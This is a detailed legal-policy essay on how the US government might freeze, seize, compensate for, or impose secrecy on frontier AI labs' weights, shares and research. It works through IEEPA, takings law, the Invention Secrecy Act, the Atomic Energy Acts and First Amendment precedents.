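Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public, and companies that do this nearly always end up with some foreign shareholders. Government lawyers could argue that these shareholders have an interest in everything the company owns, and that "any interest" includes even a tiny one.

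The lab would answer that shareholders own shares, not the company's servers or weights. This is the normal rule in company law, and it makes sense here too. If one foreign shareholder were enough to meet IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement, the law would cover almost every large American company. A court might still side with the government if a foreign state held a large stake with special rights over the technology.

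The president would have a much stronger legal basis for acting against the foreign investor's own shares. A freeze could stop the investor from selling or voting them, but it wouldn't give the government those votes. The president could also restrict a lab's dealings with foreign customers. LawAI suggests that the government could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

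#### The exemption for information

IEEPA doesn't let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020, federal judges relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

Model weights may or may not count as information. They are digital data, and the exemption covers any format, but people don't read weights as they read a book, and LawAI describes them as purely functional when it discusses whether they are protected speech. The exemption also leaves out some exports that older export laws controlled. Congress repealed those laws in 2018, so it is unclear how that exclusion applies to modern controls.

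The exemption covers only imports and exports, so it wouldn't stop the president from freezing weights inside the United States. But if weights count as information, the president couldn't use IEEPA to stop a lab from sending them to a foreign partner, and would have to rely on ordinary export controls.

#### Confiscation during hostilities

Freezing property leaves its title with the owner. IEEPA allows the government to take title only under a clause that Congress added in 2001. The clause applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and it lets the president confiscate only the property of a foreign person, organisation or country that planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack.

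President George W. Bush used the clause on 20 March 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds frozen in the United States, which he intended to use for rebuilding Iraq. In a war, a president could also use it to take an enemy government's shares in a lab, much as earlier administrations took enemy property during the world wars. But the clause doesn't cover an American company's own property.

### What the tariff ruling adds

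The broadest reading of IEEPA would combine "direct and compel" with "transfer". Under that reading, the president could order a lab to transfer its weights to a federal agency if a foreign investor's stake met the statute's requirement of a foreign interest. This is a better textual argument than the government's argument for tariffs in *Learning Resources*, based on "regulate" and "importation", which appear 16 words apart in the statute.

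The most obvious objection comes from the confiscation clause. Congress would have had little reason to limit confiscation to the property of enemies in armed hostilities if presidents could already compel anyone with a foreign shareholder to hand over property. The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a president order the transfer of frozen Iranian assets, but the Court now describes that case as "exceedingly narrow".

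The tariff ruling would also give a lab an argument that doesn't depend on the major questions doctrine. Only three justices supported that part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, but six joined the part that interpreted IEEPA by ordinary methods. They reasoned that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it says so expressly and sets careful limits. Frankfurter found the same pattern in the seizure laws. A lab could therefore argue that Congress writes "take immediate possession" when it means to allow seizure, and didn't write that in IEEPA.

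The six justices also rejected the argument that IEEPA must allow tariffs because they are milder than a complete ban on imports, which it does permit. They considered a tax a different kind of power rather than a lesser one. The government would probably argue similarly that a president who can forbid all use of a lab's model can also take the milder step of running it. A court could reply that running someone else's business is also a different kind of power.

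The government could point out that the Court didn't try to define all the president's powers under IEEPA, and that taxation belongs to Congress in a way that control of foreign property may not. The three dissenters, led by Justice Kavanaugh, would have given the president more room in foreign affairs. With these points, the government might successfully defend an order that froze a foreign government's stake in a lab or stopped the lab from serving customers in China. They would help much less in defending an order that put federal officials in charge of an American company because some of its shareholders lived abroad.

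## What can the US government take, and what must it pay?

Congress could pass a law allowing the US government to take almost anything an AI developer owns, and the owners' main remedy would be money. Existing general laws on taking property mostly cover land and buildings. The amount the owners would get is harder to predict, because courts have rarely had to value control of a company separately from the company itself.

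### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use against the owner's will. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1982), a case about a football team, the Supreme Court of California said that the only constitutional limits on this power are the Takings Clause's conditions of public use and just compensation. Neither condition restricts what kind of property the government may take.

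The public use requirement is a weak limit on takings. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a redevelopment plan because economic growth counted as a public purpose. The Court had already held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the 1984 pesticide case, that a taking needs only "a conceivable public character", even if the most direct beneficiaries are the owner's competitors. A lab would have little chance of persuading a court that national security isn't a public purpose. It is less clear whether a taking mainly to benefit other countries would qualify.

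A federal agency needs a statute to take property. Truman had none when he seized the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that an owner can't get an injunction against a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Tucker Act usually allows such a suit, and the government doesn't have to pay before it takes the property. A lab that wanted to stop a seizure, and not just be paid for it, would therefore have to focus on showing that no law authorized it.

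### What the general condemnation laws cover

The U.S. Code's *Acquisition by condemnation* (2023), the main general law, lets an officer who already has authority to acquire real estate for public uses condemn it through a court. A companion section lets the government take title immediately by filing a declaration and depositing its own estimate of the price, and an appeal doesn't delay the transfer. But this procedure applies only to land and interests in land. The U.S. Code's *Acquisition of buildings and sites* gives the head of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, a similar power over buildings and their sites.

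An agency with the right authority could use these laws to quickly take a data centre's land and building, and perhaps the power and cooling equipment fixed to them. These laws don't mention personal property, which probably includes chips in removable racks, and they don't cover model weights, contracts or shares.

California's law is much broader. When the Oakland Raiders announced a move to Los Angeles, the city of Oakland tried to condemn the team. State law allowed a city to take "any property necessary to carry out any of its powers or functions", and the state supreme court held that this included intangible property such as a football franchise. It cited an 1848 US Supreme Court decision that a franchise is property like any other. Chief Justice Bird agreed reluctantly, asking whether a city could really acquire players' employment contracts "as simply as it can acquire a tract of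 land".

Oakland eventually lost because a state appeals court held in *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1985) that the taking would violate the commerce clause, which prevents states and cities from excessively burdening interstate business. The court reasoned that the team belonged to a national league, so any regulation of its moves should come from Congress. San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, would face the same objection if it tried to condemn a lab. The city could reply that a lab isn't part of a league, and the court left open how its reasoning applied to other businesses.

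The commerce clause wouldn't stop Congress from doing what Oakland tried to do. Congress hasn't copied California's definition of property into federal law, but it could, and the 1982 decision gives good reasons to think that such a law would be constitutional.

### Patents, copyrights and model weights

If the US government uses a patent without a licence, the owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Patent and copyright cases*), but can't get an injunction. New York University's Engelberg Center interprets this as authority for the government to use any patented invention without the holder's consent. The section also covers contractors who act with the government's authorization, and has a similar rule for copyright.

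If Anthropic had a patent on a training method, the government could hire Google to use that method, and Anthropic's only remedy would be to claim money from the government. KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that Congress wanted to free contractors from liability "of every kind" for such infringement.

But section 1498 only helps a government that already has the invention or the code, because it doesn't make anyone hand them over. The section is enough for patents, which inventors have to publish, but not for software that a lab keeps secret. It also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so a joint international project couldn't rely on it for work done abroad.

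Section 1498 probably doesn't cover model weights at all, since they are most likely trade secrets. *Monsanto* is the leading case on taking those. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's data depended on what the law promised when the company submitted it:

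- Before 22 October 1972, the law made no express promise of confidentiality, so the EPA's use or disclosure of the data was not a taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, the law told companies in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had no claim.

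The government couldn't rely on the rule for the last period if it copied weights from a lab's servers without permission, because the lab wouldn't have submitted them. But Congress could require labs to deposit the weights of every new model with an agency before release, and give notice that the agency could use or share them. This might be the cheapest lawful way to obtain future models.

Labs would have a decent reply. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that raisin growers' ordinary right to sell their crop was not a government benefit granted in exchange for part of it. A lab could say the same about selling access to its model. However, the Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous and raisins aren't, and a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities is closer to a pesticide in that respect.

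*Monsanto* also means that the government can owe compensation for a copy even if the lab keeps the original. The Court held that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage of having it exclusively, so the owner loses the property once others can use it. The amount owed would depend on what the government does with the copy. If the weights never leave a classified military system, the lab keeps most of its commercial advantage and may have lost little more than sales to the government. If several countries get copies and let their companies use them, the government may owe the full market value, so pooling is likely to be the most expensive use of seized weights.

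Some scholars think courts shouldn't treat trade secrets as property protected by the Takings Clause. The law professor Amy Kapczynski argues that trade secret law used to be about fair competition and commercial morality, and that companies now use the clause to resist disclosing information such as cigarette ingredients and drug prices. If courts accepted this criticism, Congress could more easily make labs publish information about their models without compensating them. Letting the government take the weights and run the model itself without paying would be a bigger step.

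### The price of temporary control

When the government takes something that has a market price, it normally owes that price as just compensation. Courts decide the amount, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New River Collieries Co* (1923), so Congress can't set it. Temporary control of a business is harder to price, and the main precedents come from the Second World War.

In November 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash clothes for its personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers who owned the company stayed on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public until the Army left in March 1946. By then, the owners said, it had lost its customers. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for unusual wear and tear, but nothing for the loss of customers.

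In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), five justices held that rent was the right measure of compensation for the Army's temporary use of a laundry's building and machinery. They held that the government must also pay for the temporary loss of the laundry's customer relationships, to the extent that a buyer would have paid for them. Four justices objected that the Army had never used those relationships. The majority thought this was irrelevant because compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained.

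If the government ran a lab for a year and cut off its commercial customers, the lab could make the same claim. It would need "solid evidence" that the customer relationships had a value it could sell, and customers who can easily switch to another company's model may not be worth much to a buyer. The rent for the model itself could be very high, though, because rent normally covers depreciation and a leading model may lose most of its commercial value in a year. If officials kept a copy of the weights when they left, the lab could also argue that the taking was permanent and that rent wasn't enough.

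The owners would also want to know who bears any losses while the government is in charge. In May 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike. Mine managers stayed in their jobs but had to act as government agents, fly the American flag and put up signs that read "United States Property". One company, Pewee Coal, lost about $36,000 over the next five months. A lower court awarded the company only $2,241.26, the part of the loss that the court attributed to government operation, mainly higher wages paid under a War Labor Board decision.

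All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government's seizure of a coal mine was a taking, even though the old managers kept running it. A government therefore can't avoid paying just by leaving the managers in place. Five justices upheld the company's award, but for different reasons. Four thought a government that takes over a business should get its profits and bear all its losses. Justice Reed thought it should bear only the losses it causes, since otherwise a brief emergency takeover of a failing railroad could be ruinous for the government.

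This disagreement could matter more than the rent for an AI developer with huge computing commitments. The four justices would have the government pay for any losses while it was in charge, but Reed would have the owners bear the losses they would have suffered anyway. Neither view had a majority, so a lab and the government could each find support in the case.

### Who can claim the money

If the government takes shares directly from investors, each investor has a claim. But the government can also gain control by getting the company to issue it new shares. Existing investors then keep their shares but own a smaller part of the company, and they may find it much harder to sue.

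In the fall of 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend the insurance company AIG $85 billion to save it from insolvency, and demanded a 79.9% stake. Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017).

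In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2015), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve Act did not authorize the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to acquire its stake in AIG. The court called the acquisition an "illegal exaction", meaning that the government had obtained property by breaking the law. But it awarded Starr no damages, because it reasoned that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, so its shareholders had lost nothing.

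On appeal, the Federal Circuit held that claims over the government's stake in AIG belonged exclusively to AIG, so the shareholders couldn't bring them, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The court never decided whether the stake was legal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. Law & Liberty's *From Kelo to Starr* had warned that this would let the government unlawfully deprive shareholders of ownership and control as long as it didn't seize their shares.

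This route is probably a bigger threat to an AI developer's investors than the open seizure of their shares, because directors chosen by the government are unlikely to sue it on the company's behalf. Shareholders can sometimes sue in the company's name, but they usually have to ask the board first. The reason for awarding nothing is less of a threat, since a healthy lab doesn't need rescuing. It could become a threat if a government ban on the lab's models pushed the lab towards bankruptcy, though a court might not let officials benefit from a crisis they had caused.

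Congress used another method on the railroads of the Northeast and Midwest, several of which were bankrupt by 1973. It passed a law that compelled them to transfer rail property to a new company, Conrail, in return for Conrail securities and other benefits. Parties with interests in the Penn Central railroad demanded cash instead (*Connecticut Gen. Ins. Corp. v. United States Ry. Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1974). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* because the owners could still sue under the Tucker Act for any shortfall in compensation.

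Congress could similarly merge AI developers' assets into a national project and pay the owners in the project's shares. The owners couldn't stop the merger by arguing that the shares were worth too little, but taxpayers might have to make up the difference years later.

### Taking only the control

Porcaro considers how little the government might have to pay for control of a lab. He starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and still let the government choose the directors and executives.

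If a company separates votes from economic ownership, the government could take just the votes. At Anthropic, that means taking the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share, which carry no economic rights. Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay something, because control has value, but the price could be far below the value of the whole company. Other developers are vulnerable in a similar way. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes, and the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's entire board holds 26% of the company's stock.

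The general condemnation laws don't cover shares, so Congress would have to pass a law to allow the plan. That law might also have to override the company's own rules, since founder shares at many companies lose their extra votes when someone else acquires them.

Compensation law helps the government somewhat. In *Kimball Laundry* the U.S. Supreme Court counted only the value that an owner could transfer, so the government wouldn't have to pay for the strategic benefit it gets from commanding a frontier lab. If the trust can't sell its share, the government could argue that the share has almost no transferable value. But the Court also said that when people seldom trade a kind of property, its value to the owner can be evidence of what others would pay. Many buyers would pay a great deal to choose a leading lab's directors, even without a right to dividends.

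Ordinary investors would say the government had taken the valuable part of the company and left them the rest. They could quote an earlier wartime case, *United States v. General Motors*, in which the Court criticized a government that takes an owner's interest, "chops it into bits" and pays only for the bits it wants. This is a good argument against taking 51% of each investor's shares, because every investor would be left with a minority holding that might be worth less than before. It is weaker if the government takes only Anthropic's two special shares, because ordinary investors never owned those.

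Porcaro thinks these investors may have a surprisingly weak case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to put its purpose ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. The investors could answer that accepting the risk of a cautious trust did not mean accepting the risk that the Defense Department would govern the company.

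Shareholders would have a stronger case if the government used its control to destroy the company's value. Porcaro expects them to have an easier case if the government closes the company than if it runs the business much as before. Giving the weights to a joint international project could damage the company nearly as much as closing it. But the weights belong to the company, so the government could cite the AIG ruling to argue that only the company can claim compensation for them. By then, the government would control the company. A court would probably want to avoid that result, but it isn't obvious how it would do so.

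The two-share plan therefore looks cheap mostly because nobody has tested it. The government might pay little at first, then spend years defending claims for much more. It would be safer for Congress to decide in advance who can claim and how courts should value the loss, but a law that treated ordinary investors fairly would remove much of the savings.

### Negotiated stakes

The government avoids most of these problems when owners agree to give or sell it a stake. In August 2025, the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by using grants that the company had not yet received to buy new shares. It got no seat on the board. Two months earlier, it had approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in return for a golden share, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. The government had leverage in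 both deals because Intel wanted the rest of its money and Nippon Steel needed national security approval.

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. Under the plan in discussion, it would donate shares to the government, so it couldn't expect compensation for them. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about giving the government shares.

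Sanders's proposal for a half stake doesn't require the companies' consent. Tech Times reports that he also wants a 50% tax on their stock. If Congress collected such a tax in shares, it could argue that it owed no compensation, because a tax isn't normally a taking. The companies would argue that the tax was really confiscation, and they would have a much stronger case than most taxpayers because it would take half the stock of a few selected companies.

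A government stake in an AI developer could have the same legal defect that the trial court found in the AIG stake, even if the developer agreed to the deal. But if only the developer can challenge the stake, and its directors like the deal or fear the government, a court may never rule on the question.

Negotiated stakes also give the government less power over a lab than a takeover would. A passive 10% holding wouldn't entitle it to a model's weights, and a veto like the one at US Steel would only let it block a lab's actions. To contribute a lab's models to an international project, the government would have to negotiate a specific right to copy and share the weights, and with that right it would have little need for the shares.

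## Can secrecy law bring AI research under state control?

Secrecy law could give a state a lot of power over AI research without changing who owns it. It controls who may learn something, and a lab that needs permission to share its work can't freely hire, publish or sell. Existing US secrecy law covers little of what labs do, but Congress could write a stronger law modelled on the Atomic Energy Acts. Courts would probably uphold such a law against a lab that keeps its models closed, but would be less likely to uphold it against a professor who wants to publish.

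### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret even if a private inventor made it without public money. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (2017) sets out the procedure:

1. The patent office screens applications. If it thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security, it shows the application to defence agencies.
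2. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent.
3. The order lasts for up to a year. The office renews it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders can last longer during a war or a declared national emergency.
4. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary. According to the patent office's own account, USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the inventor can also ask for permission to disclose the invention to particular people.
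5. An inventor who knowingly and wilfully breaks the order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and may lose the invention along with any claim to compensation.

The inventor can claim compensation for the harm the secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. This right normally begins when the application would have been approved if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

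The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies had imposed 356 in the previous 12 months, nearly three times as many as the year before. None of the new orders was a "John Doe" order, which is one imposed on a private inventor without government support. A year later there were 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent secrecy.

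John Doe secrecy orders may violate the First Amendment, because they forbid private inventors to discuss their own work. But the Federation of American Scientists (2013) found no sign that anyone had challenged one in court on that ground. In 2018 it added that agencies hadn't released their current criteria for choosing which inventions to keep secret, so outsiders can't tell how many orders concern AI.

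The act misses most of what makes a lab valuable, because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. Labs keep their weights and best training methods as trade secrets, and officials have nothing to screen if a lab never files an application. In *How trade secrets, green tech, and Asia's rise redrew the 2024 USPTO patent map*, Buntz (2025) asks whether trade secrecy explains why AI patents haven't grown as fast as one might expect. An executive at a patent data firm told him that part of the trend comes from the patent office now classifying machine learning under broader AI categories.

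Even when an order does apply, it can't make the inventor build anything or hand over a trained model.

### Why officials can't simply classify a lab's work

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone else produce it. Most of a private lab's research meets none of these conditions, however dangerous it is.

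AI research can meet the order's subject-matter requirement. The list of topics includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could easily cover a model that finds software vulnerabilities. But basic research must stay unclassified unless it clearly relates to national security.

The government can bring more of a lab's work under the order by becoming a customer, because a model that Anthropic builds for the Pentagon is information produced for the government. Contractors who create something they think needs classifying have to protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. But a lab could turn down the contract, and signing one wouldn't make its other research classifiable. Officials could also classify their own tests of a model a lab lent them, though this probably wouldn't stop the lab from discussing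 its own copy.

A president could rewrite the classification order, but an executive order mainly binds officials. A lab that had never signed a secrecy agreement could cite the steel seizure case and argue that only Congress can forbid it to discuss its own research. If the government took over the lab, it would own the research and could classify whatever met the order's other conditions. The government would therefore find it much easier to impose secrecy on a lab it owned than to use secrecy law to gain ownership of one.

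### The nuclear monopoly

Congress has once put an entire technology under state control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it four kinds of power:

- **Material.** The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. It also owned the plants that produced this material, apart from small research facilities.
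- **Patents.** Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The act revoked existing patents of this kind and promised just compensation.
- **Reports.** People who made relevant discoveries had to describe them to the commission, unless they described them in a patent application.
- **Information.** The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, except what the commission decided was safe to publish.

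The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the monopoly. Companies could own reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. The Act narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in weapons, and it left the Restricted Data rules largely unchanged.

Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information because no official has to classify it. The definition covers "all data" on these subjects, so the government has long argued that the information is secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret", even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

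An AI version of the reporting duty would close the gap in the Invention Secrecy Act, because a lab couldn't avoid it by keeping its methods out of the patent office. The ownership rules are harder to copy. In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything the Atomic Energy Act gave the commission, because the Manhattan Project had built it with public money. A similar law for AI would take property from some of the most valuable companies in the world, and the government would have to pay for it.

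### The Progressive case

The only major court test of "born secret" was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had deduced roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified publications, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The editors sent part of the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

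The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The editors refused, and in March 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. The government argued that the article was Restricted Data even if Morland had relied only on public sources. The magazine answered that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected the article.

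Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial effort. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. Those documents were historical, and no statute had authorized the government to ask for an injunction, as the Atomic Energy Act did in this case. Warren decided that wrongly censoring the article would be less bad than allowing it and contributing to a nuclear war.

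A researcher working for the defence then found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where officials had put it by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. An appeals court heard the magazine's appeal in September. Three days later, a Madison newspaper printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher in California, that revealed much of what Morland had written. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

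The appeals court therefore never ruled. Warren's decision was preliminary and doesn't bind other judges, and he relied on the danger of the article as well as on the statute. Nobody knows whether a court would enforce "born secret" against harmless information, or against a private researcher who had never seen a government document. Government lawyers can point out that the only judge to consider the matter stopped publication, but their opponents can answer that the government gave up the case as soon as a higher court was about to decide it.

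### An atomic energy act for AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses classifying AI research in the most detail. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science, and call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent. Under the approach they discuss, certain agencies could classify AI research even when it took place outside government, and people who published it would face consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information.

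They say this needs a new law. They regard the Defense Production Act as a tool for increasing supply, not for suppressing information, and no agency has general authority over AI research. LawAI had earlier listed the Atomic Energy Act itself among the less promising existing powers for overseeing AI.

A statute would also have to say what is secret. Copying the nuclear definition and making "all data concerning advanced AI" secret would cover most of computer science. A narrower statute might cover:

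1. the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as the 10^27 operations in Forethought's plan
2. unpublished training methods that an agency has listed because they let developers build such a model with far less computing
3. unpublished instructions for making such a model do specific dangerous things, such as attack a power grid

The law would exempt research lawfully published before it took effect. Labs would have to report new methods that might belong on the list, as nuclear inventors do. Only the weights would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they are created, because a lab would know in advance that a training run would cross the threshold.

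An agency that had to update such a list through normal rulemaking would struggle to keep up with the field. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a final review of up to 90 days. Together, these steps could take seven or eight months, not counting drafting. Rules on military or foreign affairs can skip public comment, and Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the White House review as well.

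#### Vagueness

A criminal law is invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Judge Warren thought the Atomic Energy Act was clear enough, partly because its penalties apply only to people who intend a disclosure to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who have reason to believe it will.

AI is harder to define than a bomb. The design of a hydrogen bomb has essentially one use, but the same training method can improve a medical model, a spam filter and a model that writes malware. A researcher also may not know whether a method will work at large scale until someone tries it. If every important method were legally secret from the moment someone thought of it, she could commit a crime by describing her own idea to a colleague. An official list of secret methods would solve this problem, but each method would be unprotected until the agency noticed it. Rivals could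 also use a detailed published list to learn what to look for.

#### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it takes place, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think that stopping people from publishing AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint. The government would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to protect academic research most strongly, and think courts may protect commercial research less.

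Most AI research wouldn't come close to meeting this test. A paper showing how to make training 5% cheaper helps everyone a little, including people who want to build something dangerous, but the harm is neither direct nor immediate. A working recipe for a model that can shut down power grids is much more like Morland's article. Even then, the government would probably need a judge as willing as Warren to accept a danger that depended on what readers did next.

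The government could allow publication and prosecute afterwards, which avoids the rule against prior restraints. But a trial can force the government to reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks administratively. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors tend to avoid the Atomic Energy Act even when it applies. They charged Ben-Ami Kadish with espionage instead, though he had given an Israeli agent roughly 150 documents that included nuclear Restricted Data.

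The First Amendment problem is smaller for the leading labs, because they mostly don't want to publish their best methods. A secrecy law would affect them mainly by letting officials decide which employees, customers, investors and partners could see their work. A lab that lost sales as a result would probably rely more on the Takings Clause than on the First Amendment.

### Whether model weights are speech

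A developer that wants to release its weights publicly has a more direct free speech argument. The closest precedents are about computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. A federal court in California held that his source code, the version that programmers write and read, was speech.

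The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, but it stopped short of protecting object code, the version that a computer runs. It then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could do so. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have reached similar but more cautious conclusions:

- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.
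- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that code can be expressive and functional at once. It still upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree, and think weights are closer to object code because nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one. They consider training algorithms much more likely to be protected by the First Amendment, because engineers write, read and debate them. On this view, Congress could keep a finished model secret more easily than the method that produced it.

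Others would give models broader First Amendment protection. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", since they are made from expression and designed to produce it. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on the public's right to receive information and on the choices that companies make about training data and guardrails. The argument about companies' choices resembles the one a lab could make against forced retraining. It would help a company defend how it shapes a model, but it less clearly includes a right to give the model away.

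Salib, a law professor, argues that AI outputs are no one's protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has necessarily thought or endorsed what the model produces. He accepts that the First Amendment applies, but less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak.

Weights probably aren't speech in the way a research paper is, but a ban on publishing them would probably still get some First Amendment review. A judge who followed *Corley* could uphold a ban on releasing a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, because the government would be concerned with what the model does. The same judge should be much more suspicious of a ban based on the political opinions in a model's output.

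No court has settled the question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for Congress, because the protections would be a small burden on the government compared with losing the whole system in court. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to enforce a ban, and prove that the ban is justified.

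### What is already public

A secrecy law cannot take back what people already know. Physicists understood this before the government did. Mark and Scher describe how Leo Szilard and other scientists began to withhold results in 1940, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Although the basic science of fission was already public, secrecy worked in this case because the scientists withheld a particular result before their rivals had it.

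AI is in a similar position, but more of the finished product is public. Researchers have published the basic design of language models and many of the methods for training them. Anyone can also download the weights of open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

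On that measure, a US secrecy law would protect a lead of a few months. The law might protect a larger lead if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American labs, because the gap would grow once the copying stopped. But a secrecy law wouldn't prevent distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs, unless it also restricted who could use the American models.

Congress could forbid American companies to release new weights, but it couldn't make Chinese models secret. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. LawAI explains that export rules reflect this by generally exempting software that is already public. Hedlin takes nearly the opposite view to advocates of secrecy and wants the United States to develop its own safer open-weight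 models so that it doesn't leave the field to China.

### Foreign staff

The 1946 act required the FBI to investigate the commission's employees and contractors before they could see Restricted Data. A similar rule for AI would immediately affect the labs' many foreign researchers, as the export order of June 2026 did at Anthropic.

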